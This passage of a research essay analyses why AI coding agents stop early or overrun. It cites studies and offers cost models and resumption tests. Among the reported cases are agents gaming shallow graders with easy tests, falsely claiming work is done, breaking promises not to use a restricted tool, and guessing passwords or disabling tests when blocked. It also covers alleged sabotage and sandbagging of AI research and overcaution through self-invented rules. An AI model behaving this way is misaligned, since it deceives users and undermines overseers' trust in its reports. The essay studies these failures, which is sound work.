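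Since such a model can be indistinguishable from a well-meaning one, the team changed what models believed by training two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished at all costs. Each copy was then given a coding task that it couldn't complete without a restricted tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. The models came from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

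So a model's belief about the grader can determine whether it admits that it can't finish a job, and more training made this model more sensitive to that belief. But the experiment didn't test early stopping, and the belief it did test pushed the model towards finishing by forbidden means. Reward seeking would make an agent stop early only if the agent expected a shallow check.

Yuqian Fu, who has trained and evaluated coding agents, believes this is happening. *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes agents that speculate in their visible reasoning about which tests the evaluation will probably run. The agent writes a couple of easy tests based on that guess and declares the task done as soon as they pass. This leaves the edge cases uncovered and the real requirement unmet, but a monitor looking for cheating finds nothing, because the agent hasn't tampered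 with any tests or exploited a loophole. Fu adds that the problem tends to get worse in larger and more capable models. Forcing the agent to keep looping, or giving it better examples in training, reduces it a good deal.

Fu borrows the term "agentic laziness" for this from the Haiku 4.5 card, although the card uses it when discussing context limits. Fu provides no transcripts or counts. There is some outside support. Anthropic saw early versions of Opus 4.8 speculate about graders during training, and one of the GPT-5.5 agents in the Angular study planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", though that agent had a real set of tests available and didn't have to guess. The agent that decided against testing in a browser seems to have simply misjudged what its unit tests covered. An agent can write an easy check because it is guessing about the grader or because it has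 misjudged the code, and the finished work may look the same either way.

### Loops, chance and borrowed phrases

Agents sometimes get stuck repeating a command that fails, so developers have reason to train against endless loops. The researcher suggests that agents may have learned from this training to avoid anything that resembles being stuck, including slow but useful work. That would fit the early exits that followed periods of little progress, but the only direct evidence is the researcher's impression that agents sometimes try very hard to avoid loops. Penalties for failed commands could have a similar effect. The agent in *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* loses reward when a tool call is invalid or produces certain errors, and it could avoid further penalties by stopping.

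One-way selection can make an agent stop early even if training gave it no incentive to avoid work, because a single wrong decision to stop ends the run. If an agent has 200 opportunities to stop during a long job and wrongly takes each one with a probability of 1 in 200, about 63% of its runs will end early. That error rate is only an illustration, since nobody has published the rate for a real agent. If chance alone caused the early stops, we would expect repeated runs to stop in different places. Chance is also a poor explanation for agents that check their stopping conditions, find them unmet and stop anyway.

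Before any reinforcement learning, models also learn from how people write about their work. People end work sessions with remarks about good stopping points and picking things up tomorrow, and a model may reproduce these remarks when a conversation resembles the end of a session. Claude's advice to go to bed looks like such imitation, especially when Claude gives it at 8:30 in the morning. In another reply to the researcher's account, someone pointed out that training probably consists mostly of short documents and short tasks, so a very long run would be unfamiliar to the model. Nobody has tested either idea. Imitation seems to explain the wording of a stop better than its timing, which could come from reinforcement learning.

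### Notes that spread a false "done"

A false claim that work is complete can mislead later agents, or the same agent after a compaction, because they may have only the notes to rely on. The researcher saw such claims spread between agents that shared a project, and doesn't know why "done" should spread more easily than "much more work is required". One possible explanation is that an agent that believes the work is finished has no reason to check, while an agent told to continue soon finds out how much is left.

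The closest thing to a recorded example comes from *AutoCompact* (2026), on coding agents that learn when to summarize their own context. In one run, the agent's summary recorded an unresolved syntax error but still proposed finishing without further action, and the run failed because of a syntax error. After further reinforcement learning, a version of the agent wrote a summary of the same task that proposed checking the work before submitting it, and that run passed. This is a single pair of runs, but it suggests that a note can mislead through the next step it proposes, even when it describes the work accurately.

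### What each cause predicts

More than one cause can operate in the same agent, and several would lead it to stop after a long stretch of work. The causes are easier to tell apart by what should make the stops go away.

| Cause | Support so far | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalties | One experiment on smaller models, which didn't measure excuses | Training with a weaker penalty produces fewer early stops, above all on hard tasks | Early stops are just as common in a model trained without any price on length |
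| Training without compaction | Anthropic's account of Haiku 4.5, no controlled test | Stops cluster near a token limit, or near the limit used in training | Stops are unrelated to the tokens used or the limit shown |
| Graders that check part of the task | Cursor's experience with Composer | The agent skips the kinds of work that training didn't score | The agent skips scored and unscored work equally often |
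| Reward seeking | Experiments on honesty and coding style, none on stopping | An agent that expects a thorough grader works for longer | Changing the agent's belief about the grader leaves its stops unchanged |
| Training against loops | Conjecture | Stops follow repetitive steps, even productive ones | Stops are as common in varied work as in repetitive work |
| One-way selection | Certain as arithmetic, unmeasured in agents | Repeated runs stop at scattered points | Repeated runs stop at the same point with the same excuse |
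| Imitation of human text | Conjecture | Stops follow cues such as a milestone or a late hour, even before reinforcement learning | The habit appears only after reinforcement learning |
| False "done" in notes | One researcher's reports and one related pair of runs | Removing the claim from the notes makes the next agent continue | The next agent stops just as early with accurate notes |

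## Working out whether the user was better off stopping

Whatever caused the agent to stop, judging how the stop affected the user requires estimating how much work was left, how likely the agent was to get it right, and how much success would have helped the user or failure would have hurt them.

### What was left to do

A reviewer should start with the user's original request. The agent's final message is a poor guide to the remaining work because the agent may have redefined the job along the way. In the billing session, the agent wrote "Done" after the scan, so a list of remaining work based on that message would have been empty. In the 40-module migration, a reviewer would list the 40 modules and any conditions the user attached, such as keeping the function signatures, and check the repository for each. Later messages from the user may have changed the job, and the transcript should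 still contain them even if the agent lost them in a compaction.

The 26 modules that the agent calls finished also need checking, even if they pass their tests. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often open-source maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, would accept code that passes the tests. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, which counts a fix as correct if it passes a set of tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI fixes, most of which had passed, and 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing which were which. They approved only 68% of the human fixes, so their decisions were fairly noisy. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests.

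Some rejections were about style, which may not matter to someone who just needs the migration to run. In other cases the fix broke other code or didn't solve the problem. METR notes that the models had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest of them was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better. The fixes were also small, with the human versions changing about 17 lines on average, so the figure is weak evidence of how many migrated modules would be faulty.

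The remaining work may include repairs to some of the 26 modules as well as the other 14. The need for repairs can also count in favour of the stop, because if the agent has made the same unnoticed mistake in every module, carrying on would have produced 14 more modules to repair.

### Comparing going on with stopping

Suppose that a correctly migrated module is worth 30 dollars to the user, a broken one costs 60 dollars to find and repair, and every attempt costs 4 dollars in tokens. If p is the agent's chance of getting a module right, one more attempt is worth on average

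30p − 60(1 − p) − 4 = 90p − 64 dollars.

The user gains from continuing, on average, when p is above 64/90, or about 71%. If p is 90%, each further module adds 17 dollars on average, so stopping after module 26 loses the user 238 dollars over the remaining 14. If p is 60%, each further module loses 10 dollars on average, so stopping saves the user 140 dollars.

The 14 modules may differ in difficulty. If ten are routine, with a 90% chance of success, and four are difficult, with a 60% chance, the agent should migrate the ten and leave the four. Stopping at module 26 then costs the user 170 dollars, even though the agent could truthfully write that difficult modules lay ahead.

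The calculation also assumes that each module is useful on its own. If the codebase can't run with some modules on the old library and some on the new, the first 26 are worth nothing until the other 14 work. Finishing the last 14 is then worth 1,200 dollars to the user instead of 420, so the user has much more reason to want the agent to continue.

The threshold depends heavily on what happens when the agent gets a module wrong. If a test catches the mistake, the agent can discard the module, and the user loses only the 4 dollars for the attempt. A mistake that nobody can undo may cost far more than 60 dollars.

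| If the agent gets the module wrong | Chance of success needed to go on |
|---|---|
| No test catches it and the repair costs 60 dollars | 71% |
| Tests catch half of such mistakes | 57% |
| Tests catch all of them | 13% |
| The mistake destroys records worth 5,000 dollars | 99.5% |

An agent with good tests should therefore seldom stop just because it is unsure of succeeding, since little is lost by trying. METR's result is a reason not to assume that the tests catch everything. The agent should pause before an irreversible step even if it is quite confident, but until then it can keep working, for example by finishing the modules that don't touch the live records or trying the step on a copy.

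A decision that only the user can make is different because more effort doesn't improve the agent's chance of getting it right. Suppose the new library can store dates in two ways, and only the user knows which one their other systems expect. An agent that guesses has about a 50% chance of being right, well below 71%, so it should ask. But if only three of the modules handle dates, it can migrate the other 11 before it stops, which at 90% is worth $187.

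The comparison so far assumes that nobody does the remaining modules after a stop. But the user can start a new session, which matters when a long context has made the agent less reliable. Say the chance of success has fallen to 80% in the current session and would be 90% in a new one, but the handoff takes 50 dollars' worth of the user's time. Carrying on is worth 14 × 8 = 112 dollars, and the new session is worth 238 − 50 = 188. The agent was right to recommend the new session, even though carrying on would also have been better than leaving the modules undone. If the handoff took 150 dollars' worth of time, the new session would be worth only 88 dollars, and the agent should have carried on.

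There is some evidence that long sessions get worse in this way. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), a paper on automated research, cites a comparison of coding sessions that ran to as many as 100 million tokens. The agents at first improved faster than a series of independent attempts would have, but they fell behind as the sessions grew, so several shorter sessions could beat one long one on the same budget. The paper also lists premature stopping among the effects of accumulated context. A long context might therefore both cause an agent to stop needlessly and be a good reason to start a new session.

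### How well anyone can foresee failure

When an agent says that further work is hopeless, it is claiming that p is low. Several groups have tried to predict this from outside the agent, using monitors that track a run and raise an alarm if it seems likely to fail.

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to do this on SWE-bench Verified. This monitor reads the problem statement and the agent's last eight steps. It learned from whether each run eventually succeeded and how many failing tests the agent had fixed so far. It raises no alarms in the first 20 steps, when its predictions are too noisy.

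The researchers set the monitor to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. At that setting, it saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens across four models, although it had been trained on only one of them. It caught only 23% to 35% of the failing runs, and 12% to 30% of its alarms were false. A rule that just counted steps saved 10% to 12% of tokens, so much of the benefit comes from failing runs tending to be long.

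What happens after the alarm matters more to a user who wants the problem solved. With a looser setting that stopped about 25% of the runs that would have succeeded, restarting from scratch raised one model's success rate from 66.6% to only 66.8%. When the new run could also see the stopped run's edits and choose whether to use them, the rate rose to 71.8%, but this used 44% more tokens than running each task once. A stopped run may contain useful code even when the agent has reached a dead end, which is a reason to preserve that code in a handoff.

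A monitor can score well without using any information about the run it is rating. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two problems from Django, a web framework. An agent solved one problem in nine of ten attempts and the other in only one of ten. Suppose a monitor rates every attempt at the second problem as likelier to fail, whatever happens during the run. Given a successful run and a failed run drawn from all 20, it ranks them correctly 90% of the time, counting ties as half. When both runs are attempts at the same problem, it does no better than chance. Its ratings reflect only which problem is harder, which the user could have known before the agent started.

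Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, tested how much early signals add to this. They used 147,002 recorded runs from four combinations of model and harness, and compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. After 20,000 tokens, their monitors ranked the successful attempt higher about 50% of the time, no better than chance, even though nearly 88% of the runs still going in the largest dataset had already run some tests. By 60,000 tokens, the monitor for that dataset ranked the successful attempt higher 56% of the time, but fewer than a quarter of the runs were still going.

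They also adapted the monitor from *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* and got the same 50%. But they left out the training on test progress and checked at only one early point, so this doesn't quite refute the original result. The two results are compatible if useful signs of failure appear late.

Srinivasan and colleagues then replayed the recorded runs to see what would have happened if a monitor had ended some of them after 20,000 tokens and started again from scratch. They tried 224 combinations of agents, token limits and stopping rules. In 216 of them, letting the first attempt continue solved more tasks with fewer tokens, and seven of the other eight were ties. With a limit of 75,000 tokens, one agent solved 28.7% of its tasks if it continued every run and 20.7% if it restarted the half that the monitor rated lowest. A restarted run has to explore the codebase again with whatever tokens are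 left.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate that, in their main test, a monitor would have to rank attempts at the same task correctly 84% to 93% of the time for early stopping to be worthwhile. The early monitors they examined were correct 50% to 55% of the time. Failures were also harder to predict in stronger models. This agrees with *Continue or Restart?*, but the two studies share an author and one of their largest datasets, so their results are not fully independent.

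Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Before the Rollout Ends*. Their method writes scoring criteria for each task and stage, drawing on experience with related tasks, and applies them to unfinished runs. When used to choose among eight attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task, it beat the best rival method by 4.2 percentage points for one model and 2.0 for another. Better monitors may therefore be possible, because choosing well among attempts at the same task requires the kind of signal that the other two studies couldn't find early on.

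Even an accurate forecast of failure doesn't show that stopping is better, because the alternative may fail as well. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, Jain and Vedam (2026) describe an alarm that is right 90% of the time when half of all runs would succeed if left alone. If the harness restarts every run that sets off the alarm and the new attempts always fail, the overall success rate drops by five percentage points. If the new attempts succeed 80% of the time, it rises by 35. They also used 130 real runs, with five attempts by each model at each task, to make 103 comparisons between continuing and restarting. None had enough data to show which was better by their fairly strict statistical standard. A resumption test would have the same problem if it relied on a handful of reruns.

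So when an agent says early in a run that further work is hopeless, the user should take this to mean little more than that the task is hard. The agent might know something that a monitor can't see, and these studies didn't ask the agents for their own forecasts. But Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of two models, and on average these ranked attempts at the same task correctly only about 51% of the time. This makes it less likely that agents have such hidden knowledge early in a run, though simple classifiers could miss it.

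The claim is more credible if the agent points to a specific obstacle that the user can confirm, such as a refused permission. A track record also helps. The monitors judged single fixes, with no earlier results to go on, but by module 26 the migration agent has results from many modules. If 24 of the 26 worked and the other 14 are similar, the agent has no good grounds for calling those 14 hopeless. It has a much better case if the last six all failed their tests after repeated attempts.

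### Carrying on after the fix is right

Agents also keep going when they could stop. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after every step an agent took on SWE-bench tasks, then ran the benchmark's tests on each version to find the first correct one. The agents never saw these results. In successful runs by the two main models, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps came after the first correct version. Two newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, had medians of 54% and 36%.

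Agents spent about half to two thirds of these extra steps on checks, such as running tests, and most of the rest on reading files and reviewing their changes. Sometimes they changed the code again. In 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct version, the agent later broke it and submitted a failing version. In another 3% to 31%, the agent broke the fix and then repaired it.

Not all of this work was wasted. The agent can't see the benchmark's tests, so when it first gets the fix right, it can't be sure that it has. If it always stopped after its first edit, it would sometimes hand over a bug. METR's maintainers would also have wanted more work on many fixes that passed. But in most of the settings only 2% to 6% of the extra steps changed the source code, so the agents can't have done much to improve its quality. Cim and colleagues ran each task only once, so the percentages for broken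 fixes are rough.

A sensible agent would save the version that passed its own checks and compare any later change against it. It could then keep checking with less risk of submitting something worse.

### Small fixes, long jobs and blocked ones

The SWE-bench tasks are mostly small repairs with a clear end point. On longer, open-ended jobs, agents seem to make the opposite mistake. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 665 runs on AutoLab, a benchmark of research-engineering tasks such as making a program run faster. Agents get between 2 and 12 hours and can keep improving their score throughout. They chose to end 66% of the runs, at a median of 32% of the time allowed, and in most of these runs they finished by claiming that the work was complete.

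To estimate how many points the agents lost by stopping, the researchers looked at other runs by the same model on the same task that had a similar score when the agent stopped and were still working. These runs gained another 4.8 points out of 100 by the deadline. On FrontierSWE, a second benchmark with a 20-hour limit, the gain was 7.2 points. More work would therefore probably have helped, but the agents stopped too early for a user only if those points were worth several more hours of computing.

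Zheng and colleagues model this choice in much the same way as the module calculation. The value of another step is the chance of an improvement times its likely size, minus the cost of the step. Suppose two runs have each gone two hours without progress, and each has an 8% chance of improving in the next half hour, which costs the user the equivalent of half a point. The first run is already close to the best known result, so an improvement might add only 2 points. Its expected gain is 0.16 points, which is less than the cost, so it should stop. The second run is far behind, and an improvement might add 15 points. Its expected gain of 1.2 points is more than the cost, so it should continue.

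In the benchmark results, a long stretch without progress made the next improvement less likely to come soon but had no detectable effect on its size. Runs that were further behind made larger improvements. So an agent that justifies stopping by saying it has made no progress for two hours has given evidence about how soon the next improvement might come, but not about how large it might be.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 46 long tasks, most with a limit of about 90 minutes. Of the runs that fell short, 79% timed out while the agent was still working and 19% ended because the agent stopped. In 14 cases, the agent stopped with at least three quarters of the available credit but with the task unfinished. These stops were probably premature, since the agents had substantial time left. The timeouts don't show that agents stop too late, because many of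 those agents may have been doing useful work slowly.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give better evidence in *Knowing When to Stop* that the type of task matters. They took 102 repair tasks that an agent can normally solve and added obstacles, some of which only outside help could remove. In one, the agent had to fix code in a folder that it had no permission to change. When outside help was needed, 98.6% of runs gathered enough evidence to show it, usually within about the first ten steps. Yet 33.5% went on to use up their whole budget, which for most meant dozens of pointless steps. Some agents guessed passwords or disabled tests. The repairs were the same size as before, so size alone can't explain why agents stop when they do.

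Task length probably still matters, but nobody has varied it while keeping the model, the harness and the kind of work the same. The studies also define the mistake differently. Cim and colleagues call a step late if it follows a success the agent couldn't see, while Zheng and colleagues measure points an agent could have gained on tasks with no natural end.

One habit could produce all three patterns. Zheng and colleagues found that agents tend to stop just after handing in a piece of work, whether or not it improved their score. An agent that delivers something, checks it and then stops will spend longer checking a ten-line fix than writing it. On a 12-hour optimisation task, the same routine can leave most of the time unused. If an obstacle prevents the agent from delivering anything, nothing prompts it to stop. This is only a conjecture, but the migration would be a good place to test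 it, because an agent with this habit should tend to stop just after finishing a batch of modules, however many remain.

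## Resuming and rerunning the task to test the stated reason

The migration agent stopped after 26 of 40 modules and wrote that the rest needed a fresh session. Whether that was good advice depends on the agent's chance of migrating the other 14 correctly. The calculations so far use an assumed value for that chance, but a reviewer can estimate it by restarting the run from where it stopped and letting the agent continue.

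### The resumption test

A resumption test starts with a copy of everything the agent was working with when it stopped. That includes uncommitted file changes, any test database, the installed packages, and the conversation as the model last saw it. If the harness had compacted the conversation, the copy should contain the summary rather than the full history, which would restore information the agent no longer had.

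The harness and the machine should stay the same too. Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses and found that each harness had its own typical failures, whichever model it ran. In one harness, agents tended to idle until their time ran out. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that changing the computing resources for a test can shift scores by more than the few points that separate the leading models.

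Outside services are harder to copy. An agent may stop at midnight because a server is down. If the reviewer resumes the run at nine, when the server is back, every attempt may succeed even though the agent was right about the outage. The reviewer has to recreate the outage or check the server's logs before blaming the agent.

The reviewer then sends a short, neutral message such as "Continue with the task". "You have plenty of room left, please finish" would be a poor choice because it also supplies a fact. Because agents are inconsistent, the reviewer needs to repeat the test many times, starting from the same copy with the same message. Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*, describes a Shandong University study in which rerunning an unchanged setup changed the outcome on a median of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks.

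The scores should come from checks the agent didn't write, such as tests stored where it can't read them, because an agent's own unit tests can miss a great deal, as they did in the Angular study. Scoring the files is also safer than going by how a run ended. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, found that 22 of 81 runs cut off by a time limit had already produced a passing fix. The reviewer should also score the saved copy before resuming it, in case the job was already finished or some of the 26 modules were already broken.

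Say that 17 of 20 resumed runs finish the migration and pass the checks. The observed success rate is 85%, but 20 runs leave a good deal of uncertainty. With p as the observed rate and n as the number of runs, a standard 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Here the interval runs from about 64% to 95%. Three successes in three attempts would give 44% to 100%, so a couple of reruns leave the success rate very uncertain.

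In the earlier example, the 14 modules were worth 420 dollars to the user and cost 56 dollars in tokens. The agent didn't need to stop, because even a 64% chance of finishing them would have justified going on, provided the tests caught any failure and the user could discard the result.

The reviewer should check how each of the three unsuccessful runs failed. If the agent migrated all the modules but left bugs in them, the job is harder than it looks. If it stopped again at module 31 with another remark about a fresh session, the run is evidence about the agent's habits but not about the difficulty of the last nine modules. The reviewer should count these two outcomes separately, because otherwise the task could look impossible just because the agent always quits.

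The agent also made the more specific claim that a fresh session would do better. Testing this requires a second set of runs that start in a new session from the agent's handoff. If 19 of 20 of those succeed, the new session may have a slight advantage over resuming, but 20 runs of each kind are too few to distinguish results this close.

A full test of this stop would cost 20 × 56 = 1,120 dollars in tokens, not counting the second set. That is more than the modules are worth, so a user who only wants them migrated should just type "continue" once and see whether the agent finishes the work. Repeated runs make more sense for someone studying a model's behavior, who can test a sample of stops and spread the cost over many users.

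### What a successful resumption leaves open

An unnecessary stop can still be honest, because the agent had to decide without seeing the 20 continuations the reviewer has seen. If each of the previous six modules had needed several attempts, the agent might reasonably have expected trouble, even though the last 14 turned out to be easy. Monitors trained on thousands of runs can barely predict failure early in a run, so it would be unfair to treat every wrong forecast as an excuse.

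Telling the agent to "continue" also gives it new information. Before the message, the agent might have been unsure whether the user would accept the cost of the remaining work or want to look at the first 26 modules. Afterwards, it knows that the user has read its report and wants more. An agent that was waiting for permission would now finish the job, and so would one that had been avoiding the work until someone pushed it.

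To separate the effect of the resuming message, the reviewer can restore the run to the moment before the agent's closing message, add nothing, and let the model write that step again. If the model stops in 18 of 20 replays but finishes in 17 of 20 resumptions, the resuming message made the difference. Whether the agent needed that message depends on the original request, since an agent told to finish all 40 modules without checking in already had permission to continue.

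If the agent stops in only 2 of 20 replays, the original stop was mostly bad luck. A long run gives the agent many chances to stop, and a single stop ends the run, so even an unlikely stop can eventually happen. The harness should therefore ask the agent to reconsider before it ends the run, and there is little point in looking for the motive behind one stop.

### Changing one thing at a time

In a variation test, the reviewer reruns the same situation with one change and records whether the agent still stops. If a real obstacle caused the stop, the agent should continue once the obstacle is gone, but changing an irrelevant detail should make no difference. For example, an agent that stops because it can't write to a folder should continue once it has permission, but should still stop if the reviewer only renames the project.

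These runs use less compute than full resumptions because the agent doesn't need to finish the task. The reviewer restores the run to shortly before the stop and watches the next 20 or 30 steps. One step would be too few because the agent might make one more edit and then write the same closing message.

| What the reviewer changes | What stays the same | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| Context remaining: the harness reports 20% or 80% of the window left | The conversation and its real length | A belief about space from real trouble with a long conversation |
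| Compaction: the harness says it will summarize at the limit, or that the run will end there | The files and the space left | A response to the limit from a habit of wrapping up near it |
| Tedium: the remaining modules are nearly identical or all different | How often agents succeed when made to finish them | Avoidance of repetitive work from avoidance of difficult work |
| Stated review: the user says that a full test suite will check everything, or that nobody will | The task and the real checks | Effort that depends on being checked from effort that doesn't |
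| Stated cost: the user says that tokens are free, or that the budget is tight | The task and the real price | Concern for the user's budget from a price on length learned in training |

The tedium comparison is the hardest to build, because repetitive modules are usually easier as well. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) offers a good model. The study used six pairs of codebases that had the same external behaviour and architecture but differed in how tidy the code was. Agents made some pairs by messing up a clean codebase and others by cleaning up a messy one, so that the editing wouldn't favour one side. Over 660 Claude Code runs, tidiness made no difference to how often the agent passed hidden tests, but on the cleaner code it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and revisited files 34% less often. A reviewer could build tedious and varied versions of the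 migration in the same way, and confirm that they are equally difficult by forcing some runs to finish both.

Responding to one of these changes can be reasonable. An agent may well stop earlier, for example, if the user says the budget is tight. But the response should fit the agent's explanation. If an agent says it stopped because its context window was nearly full, that wasn't the reason if it stops at module 26 however full the harness reports the window to be, and continues only when the remaining modules are made more varied.

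The reviewer needs more runs to detect smaller effects. If the agent stops in 14 of 20 runs when shown a low token count and in 4 of 20 when shown a high one, the gap is 50 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 19 to 70, so the reviewer can conclude that the displayed count affects whether the agent stops. If it stops in 14 and 11 runs instead, the gap is 15 points and the interval runs from about −14 to +41, so the count might have no effect or quite a large one. Detecting a 15-point gap reliably would take around 160 runs per condition.

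Changing one thing at a time can also miss a cause. If a low token count and a row of identical modules are each enough to stop the agent, it will still stop when only one is removed, and the reviewer may wrongly rule out both. Testing all four combinations reveals this, because the agent continues only when both are gone.

Results from one model may not carry over to another. The blog post *Trying to Trick Claude About Urgency* describes giving Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus the same coding tasks with different assurances that the work wasn't urgent. Four of the assurances improved Sonnet's code, but all of them made Opus do worse than a neutral prompt did.

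### Sonnet 4.5 and the larger window

In September 2025, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, ran into a stopping problem and solved it with something close to a variation test. *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5* (Marcu, 2025) reports that the new Claude model behaved so differently from earlier ones that the company had to rethink how Devin was built. One difference was that Sonnet 4.5 changed its behaviour as its context window filled up.

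*'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Cognition saw the model start summarizing its work and making quicker decisions near its context limit so that it could finish, which Cognition called "context anxiety". The model sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that it was running out of space, even though it had plenty left. It consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, and its estimates were very precise.

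The underestimates are odd, because Anthropic says that Sonnet 4.5 automatically receives a running token count. Nolan's report doesn't explain the discrepancy. A precise number in a closing message isn't evidence that the agent measured anything. The harness has the true count, so a reviewer can check the agent's number against it.

Cognition fixed this by enabling a version of the model with a million-token window but capping its use at 200,000. The model then appeared to have plenty of room, and it stopped taking shortcuts. The conversation was as long as before, so if the model had been rushing because 150,000 tokens of history confused it, the larger window shouldn't have helped. The model's estimate of its remaining space therefore seems to have caused the shortcuts.

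Many of those stops were therefore sincere mistakes, and a harness that corrects the estimate, or makes it irrelevant, deals with the cause directly.

The evidence is limited. Nolan gives no counts of runs before and after the change, and the million-token version was in beta, so it may have differed from the standard one in other ways. The fix also leaves the agent unprepared for the cap at 200,000 tokens, because it acts as if it had 800,000 left. The harness therefore has to save the agent's work and summarize the conversation before the cap. Cognition acknowledged that it now had to plan around when the model would summarize by itself and when Devin needed to step in.

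Reports about later Claude models are mixed. Opus 4.5 still tended to stop just before its context window ran out, and Fable 5 still occasionally trims its work when the harness displays a countdown. But in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Silas Alberti, head of research at Cognition, says Fable 5 made real progress for eight hours straight after being asked at bedtime to keep working until morning. Alberti says earlier models could stay on task for an hour at most.

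That is a customer story on the developer's own website, and it reports no failure rate. Alberti also told the agent not to stop, which already removes much of the doubt that being told to "continue" would remove. The story doesn't mention context limits or whether Devin still needs the larger window. People now use "context anxiety" loosely for early stopping in general, but Mythos 5 gave up its literature search with plenty of tokens left and the remaining count visible to it. Cognition's fix would not prevent a stop like that.

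### The sabotage accusations of November 2026

In late November 2026, several developers accused Claude of deliberately damaging their work. According to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude sabotages AI research after viral claims* (2026), the AI developer Pietro Schirano wrote on 24 November that Claude models try to sabotage research "at every stage". Schirano had made an add-on that sent such work to OpenAI or Google models instead. Three days later, a developer called Astropulse compared an image model built with Claude, after 24,000 training steps, with one built with Google's Gemini Neon, after 4,000. Astropulse said that Gemini had then found harmful changes in every codebase Claude had touched.

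This is a more serious charge than stopping early, but in both cases the agent is accused of doing less than it could and giving some other account of the result. The accusation is also easy to turn into a variation test, because the alleged trigger is the subject of the work. Astropulse's comparison is not such a test, because it replaced one company's agent with another's and so changed everything about the model at once. It also shows only one result from each agent.

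Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied the charge on X, writing that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work". Arbus admitted that the company had secretly limited some AI research on Fable 5 for two days in June, and called this a mistake. The German news site KIberblick points out in *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026) that Anthropic had issued no formal statement by 28 November, although Arbus wrote on the company's behalf. Arbus attributed some of the reports to overcaution. According to 虎嗅网's *刚刚，A社否认"投毒AI研究"* (2026), a Chinese news report, this included Claude holding too firmly during long tasks to rules it had made up.

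That last suggestion could explain some early stops as well. An agent that wrote "pause after each batch for review" in its notes on the first day may still follow that line on the third, even though the user never asked for pauses. A reviewer can delete the line from the saved notes and rerun the last few steps.

The June episode complicates testing such claims from outside. Anthropic's hidden limits changed prompts or adjusted the model's internal workings while it served requests. A variation test run during those two days might have found that quality dropped on certain AI research topics, but it couldn't have shown whether the cause was a habit from training or something the company had switched on that week.

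Xinya Du (2026) tested the accusations in *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* by giving Claude Code identical tasks and changing only the text before them. Some sessions had no extra text. In a second group, Du told Claude Code that the code would become training data for a new language model. In a third, Du added that no human would review the output.

In the main task, from the KernelBench benchmark, the agent had to speed up parts of neural networks by writing GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. A kernel succeeded if it compiled, gave correct results on fresh inputs and ran faster than the standard version in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. In the other task, the agent had to fix a bug that Du had planted in the training code of nanoGPT, a small language model.

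KIberblick's *Claude-Sabotage* (2026), which covered the study on 29 November, counts 295 sessions with Opus 5.5. Of these, 81 were on nanoGPT, which leaves 214 on KernelBench.

| Measure | No extra text | Training data and no review |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, first run: success rate | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| KernelBench, first run: sessions that hit the 20-minute limit | 5% | 39% |
| nanoGPT: turns per session | 4.8 | 5.7 |
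| nanoGPT: sessions that found the right fix | all | all |

The drop from 0.92 to 0.69 is weaker evidence for the accusation than it looks, because the first run used only eight neural network designs. When Du repeated it with 36 others, the gap shrank from 25% to 7%, with a 95% interval from 25% worse to 11% better. The larger run is therefore compatible with no effect, and also with a drop as large as the first. The sessions that mentioned only training data did worse than those that also ruled out human review, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Claude does more damage when nobody is watching.

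The time limit may have contributed to the first result. Seven of the sessions that ran out of time had saved a kernel, and five of those kernels passed. Counting all seven sessions as failures would have treated five slow sessions as if they had produced bad kernels.

The extra effort was more consistent than the loss of quality. In the first KernelBench run, the full text raised the measures of session cost by 42% to 62%. On nanoGPT, the agent took 19% more turns, although the median session still lasted about 91 or 92 seconds. Du argues that this doesn't look like sandbagging, because the agent did more work, and suggests that it may have been checking its work more thoroughly. One would also expect an agent that avoids work when nobody is checking to do less. Still, more turns don't rule out sabotage, since an agent could waste a user's money by taking unnecessary steps.

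Both tasks had weaknesses as tests of quality. Every nanoGPT session succeeded, so no condition could do better than another. In the first KernelBench run, comments in the checking script revealed the purpose of the study. These comments were the same in every condition, but their effect on the agent may have depended on the text that came before the task. Du also tested only Opus 5.5, not Fable 5.2, whose AI research abilities Anthropic had deliberately limited in training.

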